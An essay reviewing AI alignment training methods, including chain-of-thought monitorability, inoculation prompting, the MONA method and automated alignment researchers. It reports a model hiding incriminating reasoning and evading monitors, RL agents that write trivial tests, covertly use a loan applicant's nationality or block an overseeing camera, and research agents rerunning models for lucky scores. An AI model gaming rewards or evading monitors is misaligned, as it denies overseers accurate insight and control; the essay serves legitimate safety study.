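On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI called full safety cases a "north star" and offered some initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This guideline goes further than the 2025 position paper. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that the company had introduced safety cases and now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

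Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

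The second claim has become harder to defend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

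OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, a less revealing model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

The overview doesn't explain why monitorability fell, but Astra's architecture might have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before writing a token. In the example with 60 layers, ten loops would cover all 600 steps, so the model could finish the plan without writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow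 a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper. That paper named new architectures as a threat and suggested that developers document any decision to use one. The suggestion now has some official backing in Europe, because the EU's code of practice has developers report on monitorability in a filing to the AI Office. A rule about graders can't replace this reporting, because a developer could follow the rule in every episode and still end up with a model whose reasoning reveals little.

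### Permission to misbehave in training

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else a model learns from misbehaviour it may pick up in training. Marks and colleagues credit the method to two 2025 papers, one by Wichers and colleagues and one by Tan and colleagues. If engineers suspect that a coding task rewards cheating, they add a sentence to the training prompt that permits cheating on that task. They don't change the checker, the reward or the algorithm. On the persona account, a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions, so training on its answers doesn't imply a dishonest character.

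The teaching control in the insecure-code experiments supports this, and Anthropic's 2025 experiments on reward hacking do too. The reward hacking experiments are more relevant to current training recipes because the model was rewarded for cheating during RL. They don't establish that Anthropic trained any released Claude model this way, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether it did.

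A model trained with such a prompt might learn to misbehave whenever it has permission. It would then look fine in tests that leave the permission out, even if its character had changed. Maxime Riché and a co-author raised this problem in a February 2026 post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński's team found in GPT-4.1 after training on the teaching control is consistent with this. The problem could matter in ordinary use, because a programmer who types "just make the tests pass" may come close to the wording that permitted cheating in training. Developers who use the method should also test the model with prompts that resemble the permission.

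Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, developers should instead clean up their training data and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. When this works, it is better than inoculation because the model has to learn to solve the task. But Redwood Research warns that penalising the cheating that developers notice may push a model towards cheating they don't notice. Inoculation avoids that pressure because it penalises nothing, but it leaves the habit of cheating in place. A developer could reasonably fix the exploits it knows about and use inoculation on tasks where it suspects others.

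### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action sets up a later payoff. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In state $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a$ with the highest total of present and expected future reward:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

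Here $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

1. The model takes one step, such as writing a message or calling a tool.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, judges how useful the step looks for the overall goal, without seeing what it leads to.
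3. RL reinforces the step using only its own reward and approval.
4. The model takes the next step, and the reward for that step has no effect on how RL treats the earlier one.

Suppose a coding model writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The grader checks only whether each test is correct, so thorough and trivial tests both score 1.0. The program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests or 0.95 on the trivial ones (these numbers are invented). Ordinary RL rewards the model for the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 1.95 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only for the tests' own score, which is 1.0 either way, so it favors neither kind. If the overseer values thoroughness, the approval reward will favor thorough tests. Otherwise the choice depends on habits the model already had, so MONA removes an incentive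 to cheat without guaranteeing that the model won't.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary RL agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. The proof uses a diagram of what affects what, and it holds for any kind of network and any source of approval, as long as the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. Like the theorems about power-seeking, this one describes incentives and can't show what a particular network will learn.

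### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, as in the example. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with ordinary RL wrote overly simple tests and earned high training rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned lower training rewards but wrote better programs.

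In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Neither ordinary RL nor MONA triggered the monitor much. But the model trained with ordinary RL scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without that information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

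In the loan experiment, the incentive to use nationality came from the reward for the final decision, and MONA removes that incentive. The result does not seem to show that penalising what a model writes teaches it to conceal things. In one run the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

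The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent got 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent that first obstructed the camera could score with both blocks. If the intended route takes 5 steps and the route that obstructs the camera takes 20, they earn 0.95 and 1.80 points. The MONA agent never learned to obstruct the camera, but agents trained to look further ahead did.

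The overseer has to approve each step based on a prediction of its results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of each step with the actual result when a frozen model finished the task from there. The loan decisions again depended on the applicant's nationality. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the frozen model.

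MONA will also, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, and it can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. An intermediate version of MONA lets RL count the rewards of the next few steps. In the grid, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but also made blocking the camera more likely. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test outputs.

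Farquhar and colleagues advise developers not to use MONA on current systems, where better monitoring should be enough, and present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. There is no public sign that anyone has trained a released model with MONA. The language-model tests had only two steps, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a task with hundreds.

### What separates the adopted from the unadopted

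| Restriction | Extra work | What the developer gives up | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders don't read reasoning | Checks on every training environment | Feedback on how the model reasons | An OpenAI guideline, with accidental breaches |
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence in the affected prompts | Some pressure to solve tasks honestly | Tested close to Anthropic's production training |
| MONA | A judgement on every step | Strategies the overseer can't foresee | Small experiments |

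The loss in measured performance seems to explain much of the difference. Hiding the reasoning from graders lowered performance very little in 2025, because a checker for mathematics or code needs only the final answer. The rule mostly described what RLVR already did. It restricts developers more when they use language models as graders again, as Xiaomi and DeepSeek have, because such a grader can read everything the model writes and might judge it more accurately by doing so.

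It also matters when the benefits arrive. Readable reasoning helps developers today, for instance when they want to know whether a model failed a test because of a bug in the test. MONA would lower scores now to protect against systems that its inventors think don't exist yet. It also conflicts with the trend in recent training methods, which reward agents for the outcome of longer and longer tasks. With only three cases, other explanations are possible. For example, researchers at several of the companies had publicly backed the broader aim of keeping reasoning monitorable, although their paper left open whether graders should ever read that reasoning.

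### Whether distillation brings the problem back

All three restrictions apply to an RL stage, but a later model may get much of its behaviour from imitating earlier ones. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes uses supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of previous models, so a new model could inherit reasoning that reveals too little even if no grader reads its own reasoning. The reviewer thinks this inheritance, or the indirect effect of rewarding good-looking answers, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI's guideline is about graders in RL, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning on old reasoning.

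On-policy distillation raises the problem more directly, because the teacher scores the student's text token by token. If that text includes the reasoning, training pushes the student's reasoning to resemble the teacher's. This may be harmless if nobody graded the teacher's reasoning. But with ten teachers, a developer would have to know how each teacher, and every model it learned from, was trained. The developer would then have to defend the broader claim that graders saw neither this model's reasoning nor that of any model it learned from.

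Inoculation could fail more simply if a teacher model that learned to cheat under a prompt permitting it sometimes cheats without the permission too. A student model trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts would then be trained on cheating that nobody asked for, which is the condition that produced emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiments. Engineers could add the permission to the student's prompts, but they would have to know which prompts needed it.

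On-policy distillation commonly ignores a token's effect on later tokens, so like MONA it optimises one step at a time, with the teacher's probability in the role of approval. But a teacher trained by ordinary RL has learned which early steps lead to reward later, so its approval still depends on outcomes. The frozen model in the loan experiment brought the hack back for a similar reason. If a teacher has learned to write trivial tests because they are easy to pass, it will give them a high probability, and the student will learn to write them without ever being rewarded for passing. To keep MONA's protection, a developer would probably have to train the teachers with MONA too, and nobody has yet tested whether that would be enough.

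## Research time against recipe lifetime

A theorist often needs a year or two to answer a question about a training method, and by then developers may have replaced it. Researchers disagreed about how to handle this even before the current methods existed. Some advise working only on ideas that would survive the next change, while others would study current systems and redo the work when the systems change. Redoing the work has become easier now that AI systems can do some of the research, though they may also make training methods change faster.

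### Problems and principles that outlast a method

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier described what he called a paradigmatic gap in AI safety. Researchers often defended technical work on current systems as preparation for much more powerful ones. Gauthier thought this ignored the chance that engineers would build AI quite differently by the time those arrived. He compared the situation to New York in the 1890s, which had more than a hundred thousand horses, whose manure and carcasses threatened public health. A sensible engineer would have worked on clearing the waste, since a growing city couldn't do without horses. Cars then replaced the horses, which ended the waste problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers.

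A solution can also become useless while its problem remains. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but the methods for dealing with a bolting horse are nothing like airbags or traffic lights. Gauthier therefore wanted safety researchers to ask, for each doubtful assumption, whether their problem would still exist and their solution would still work if the assumption were false.

He listed features of machine learning that he thought could disappear, including reinforcement learning, gradient-based learning and the separation of training from deployment, and he expected most of his list to be obsolete within decades. Those three were still in place eight years later, although developers had rebuilt post-training several times. He also suggested that the problem of specifying rewards might disappear, but Xiaomi's engineers were still struggling with it in 2026. This suggests that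 broad features of machine learning change much more slowly than recipes do, though it doesn't refute him, because the period he gave is far from over.

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave advice on choosing work that lasts. His main example was a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a conserved quantity. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere, and energy is conserved because they are the same at all times. Noether's proof covered only classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did. Wentworth looks for principles simple and general enough to outlast their original proofs in this way. He hopes one of them is his own Telephone Theorem, according to which information passed on over a long enough distance is either completely lost or almost perfectly preserved.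 He expects some version of it to survive even if later theorists define "information" and "distance" differently.

Wentworth doesn't recommend ignoring the next AI paradigm, but he doesn't recommend trying to jump straight to it either, because there are too many candidates and existing principles help to rule some out. He had worked at startups that needed to show results within about two years and that replaced most of their code within one. Knowledge about users lasted, as did the occasional well-designed software library, so it made sense to spend the first year on those. He thought the next paradigm was less than five years away, which would put many alignment projects in a similar position.

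To recognise a lasting principle, he mostly advises asking the question and trusting one's instincts. That may be harder than it sounds. For example, many recipes have dropped the KL penalty, but its algebra is still useful because it also describes on-policy distillation. Few people in 2022 would have had a reason to expect that.

Wentworth's example of work that did not carry over was Chris Olah's research on the internal workings of image networks. He wrote that Olah's team had to restart from roughly nothing when the field moved to transformers. A reader replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers, probably because its skills transferred, and that the idea of circuits (small groups of connected features that carry out a recognisable computation) had transferred well. Both could be right, since the team could reuse its skills and the idea of circuits even though it could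 not reuse its descriptions of particular image networks. The team's fast progress is only weak evidence that its skills transferred, because nobody can compare it with the same team without the earlier experience.

### Whether work on language models would transfer

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly assumes that AI development will continue within the current paradigm. One reason is that a safety plan should be "anytime", meaning developers could use it whenever dangerous systems arrive, and systems that arrive soon will probably resemble current ones. The paper also argues that a rival paradigm would start far behind in expertise and investment, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, the plan would be much less relevant, but the danger would also be less pressing. If another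 paradigm replaced the current one, many of the paper's plans would no longer be appropriate.

The paper defines the paradigm as learning and search driven by growing computation and data, with better algorithms to make use of them. By that definition, the move from RLHF to checkers and then to many teachers was not a paradigm shift. Under every recipe since 2022, the plan needs an accurate way to judge whether an AI's action is good or bad. But the definition is so broad that anyone applying the plan would have to work out the details again for each recipe.

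Steve Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to come from "brain-like AGI", which *Foom & Doom 2* describes as a much bigger shift than the one from recurrent networks to transformers in language processing. If he is right, a theory that holds across every recipe for language models could still fail. In *Foom & Doom 1* he complains that many researchers grant that AI methods may change, then answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

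Another alignment researcher argued in 2026 that research on language models would be useful even then. Much of it consists of experiments that people could repeat on a different kind of AI if they could train it to do specific things. Tests that only send inputs and read outputs would need no changes. Researchers could reuse coding tasks that reward cheating to see whether the new system became misaligned. Trusted language models could also help build and monitor the new system. The researcher conceded that research on written reasoning would transfer badly, and that a test which reliably detects flattery in a language model might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently.

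This argument supports theory less than it supports experiment. Someone with a new kind of AI can rerun an experiment without knowing why it gave the old result, but to reuse a theorem they have to check that the new system satisfies the theorem's premises. If it doesn't, they need a new proof.

*My research agenda and work* proposes predicting the design of the first AI capable of taking over, as a middle course between studying current systems and proving things about idealised agents. Its author gives a 50–90% chance that this AI will be a language model with added abilities such as lasting memory and better control of its own thinking. A good forecast would let theorists start before the recipe exists, but their work would then also depend on the forecast being right. The author admits that early work from 2023 was largely wrong about how fast such additions would become useful and in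 what order, though it correctly anticipated the importance of step-by-step reasoning.

### A rough calculation

The trade-off between a result's usefulness and its lifetime is easier to see with numbers. As an illustration, suppose that the premises of a result fail at a constant rate and last $L$ years on average. The chance that a result which takes $T$ years to produce still applies when it is finished is then

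$$P(\text{still applies}) = e^{-T/L}$$

The table compares a recipe-specific result with a lifetime of one year and a more general result with a lifetime of five years. The last column shows how many times more valuable the recipe-specific result must be, when it applies, to be as good a choice as the general one.

| Years of research | Still applies if $L = 1$ | Still applies if $L = 5$ | Value ratio needed |
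|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 14% | 67% | 5 |
| 4 | 2% | 45% | 25 |

A two-year project on the current recipe therefore has to be about five times as valuable when it applies. That may be achievable, because a recipe-specific result can give a developer definite advice, such as which tasks to check for cheating, while a theorem that holds for every agent may give almost none. The requirement becomes very hard to meet for a four-year project.

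The comparison assumes that a result is used once, for example to inform one decision about a release. If the result is useful in every year that it applies, lifetime matters more. A result that still applies when the project ends will apply for another $L$ years on average, so at the start of the project its expected useful life is $L e^{-T/L}$. For a two-year project, that is about seven weeks when $L$ is 1 year and 3.4 years when $L$ is 5 years, a ratio of about 25.

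Each extra premise also shortens a result's life. If premises fail independently, their failure rates add, so three premises that each last four years on average will all hold for only 16 months on average. The result of a two-year project that needs all three has a 22% chance of still applying when the project ends, compared with 61% if it needs only one. Premises often fail together, as several assumptions about RLHF did in 2025, and then each extra premise shortens the result's life by less.

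A constant failure rate treats an assumption that has held for decades like one that appeared last month. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relies instead on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. It dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and infers that the next advance as big as the transformer is about nine years away, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. These figures fit a simple formula in which something $a$ years old lasts another $T$ years with probability

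$$\frac{a}{a+T}$$

An assumption about transformers would then have an 82% chance of surviving a two-year project, one about deep learning 89%, and one about a training method introduced last year 33%. These estimates fit the record of post-training better than a single rate for everything would. However, the post uses the law to estimate when a new advance will arrive, and a new advance may not replace an old one. Chatbots, for example, still build on the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. The post also forecasts faster progress than the law implies, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly.

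### What the calculation leaves out

Parts of recipes return after developers drop them, as learned graders have. Suppose a premise lasts $L$ years on average and, once dropped, comes back after $R$ years on average. If it holds today, the chance that it holds in $T$ years is

$$\frac{L}{L+R} + \frac{R}{L+R}\, e^{-T\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{R}\right)}$$

With $L = 1$ and $R = 3$, the premise of a two-year project holds when the project ends about 30% of the time, more than double the 14% in the table. This ratio is larger for longer projects, because the chance never falls below 25%. A theorist can also shelve a result until its premise holds again.

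The calculation also treats a result as worthless once a premise fails, although a mathematician may be able to repair the proof in a few weeks. A theorist who has spent two years on RLHF will understand the next method sooner than a newcomer would. Research can also stay relevant longer by influencing what developers do next. OpenAI's guideline against letting graders read a model's reasoning came 14 months after a paper by researchers at several companies called for protecting that reasoning. The paper may not have caused the guideline, but results that developers hear about early may shape the next recipe. That is a reason to publish partial results instead of waiting for the full theorem.

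Slow work may not be the main reason that research falls behind. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records and calculated the time from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication. The average rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomised trials used especially old models because 62% of them studied a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. Only 22 trials studied such a family, however, so a modest delay caused by the length of trials could have gone unnoticed.

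*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a similar problem in five fields, including law and education. The median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points below the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests. Those papers may have been more careful, or the estimated test dates for the others may have inflated the larger figure.

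These studies are about evaluations, and a proof is harder to update than a test. Still, theorists also choose what to study, and RLHF remains attractive because its mathematics is tidy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. Theorists can do something similar by waiting until late in a derivation to specify the training objective, as Huang and colleagues did in their theory of fine-tuning.

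### Automated alignment researchers

The calculation changes a great deal if research takes days. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that looks for ways to train away a known fault. They built it during a fellowship programme at Anthropic and tried it on ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

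1. Four AI agents survey the published methods for reducing one fault.
2. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing how it performs.
3. A monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or imitate a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
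5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent begins again. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

For each of three to five safety tests, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each test, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.50 of the gap on one test and 0.08 on another, the ordinary average is 0.29 but the geometric mean is 0.20. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

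For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven faults the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that point. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

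Inference for an agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 plus the GPU time. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for one eight-hour day. At the agents' price, a developer could repeat the search for every new recipe. Even if recipes last only a year, a two-day project has a 99.5% chance of finishing while its assumptions still hold, so there is little reason to avoid recipe-specific work.

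That applies only to work of this kind, because the agents needed a score to improve, and a theorem about what a training method encourages does not come with one. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the capability check did not flag these drops because it could detect only larger ones. A second monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases the agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score, and none of the cheating produced a reported method. The agents also relied heavily on older literature. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, which most leading recipes had already dropped.

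Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which many current recipes include. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless, so a developer might need to run the agents again after every later stage.

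A second experiment came closer to real development. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

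AI systems can also speed up work on new training methods, and the formula depends only on the ratio of $T$ to $L$. If alignment research and recipe change both become ten times faster, a two-year project takes ten weeks, recipes last five weeks, and the chance of finishing in time is still 14%. If recipes change ten times faster but alignment research becomes only four times faster, the chance falls below 1%, and even for the general result with a five-year lifetime it falls from 67% to 37%. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect alignment research to speed up less. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, and a researcher would need many such runs to study them, while improvements in capability are often easier to measure.

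Google DeepMind's plan also relies on automation. Each generation of AI would help align the next, which the company's paper calls bootstrapping. This works only if the earlier system is trying to do the job well, since people may be unable to check novel research for sabotage. Work on today's recipe could then matter long after that recipe has been replaced, because it would affect the systems that align later ones.

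### Models that keep learning after release

Most results that alignment theorists have proved concern a model whose weights stay fixed after training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) calls this the frozen model paradigm. Developers train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so people use the same model that testers examined. Under continual learning, a model's weights would change while people use it, so test results would describe an earlier version of the model.

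The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. When it refuses to explain a security flaw, some users reply, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. The assistant gradually learns to give way to anyone who pushes back. It no longer gives the refusals that testers recorded before release, even though nobody has attacked it and its developer has not changed the recipe. For the calculation, this means that a premise about a model's behaviour could fail within weeks for one copy and hold for another.

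As of January 2026, the article judged that frontier models did not yet have continual learning at scale and that it was still fairly distant. The article also distinguishes continual learning from memory, since an assistant that looks up notes from earlier conversations keeps the same weights, and its developer can delete a harmful note. But *My research agenda and work* argues that lasting memory already makes alignment less stable, because what a system remembers can change how it acts. A theorem about fixed weights would still hold for an assistant with notes, but the notes become part of the input and may lead the assistant into situations that nobody tested.

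The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a drift bound as one remedy. Under it, a model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined or be tested again. How well this works depends on the distance used. Suppose a model answers a million requests a day and one answer in a million is dangerous. If learning raises that rate to one in a thousand, the model gives about 1,000 dangerous answers a day instead of one, but the KL divergence from the tested version can be as small as 0.006 nats per answer. A bound loose enough to allow useful learning would probably also allow this increase. Developers would have to measure drift in the dangerous behaviour itself, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

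Another approach is to include the earlier behaviour in the training objective. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, points out that standard RLHF assumes a single round of alignment on a fixed set of preferences, whereas laws, norms and known faults keep changing. In simplified notation, its loss for continual alignment is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{now}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \gamma\, M_{\text{old}}$$

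The first term fits the model to current preferences. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the model for moving away from earlier versions that developers had aligned, and the optional third term uses stored records of past preferences. If $D$ is a KL divergence from one approved version, the first two terms have the same form as the RLHF objective of 2022, and theorists could reuse much of what they know about its solution. If developers keep replacing the approved version with the latest one, the penalty sets no fixed limit on drift, as with the resets in *Scaling Up RL*.
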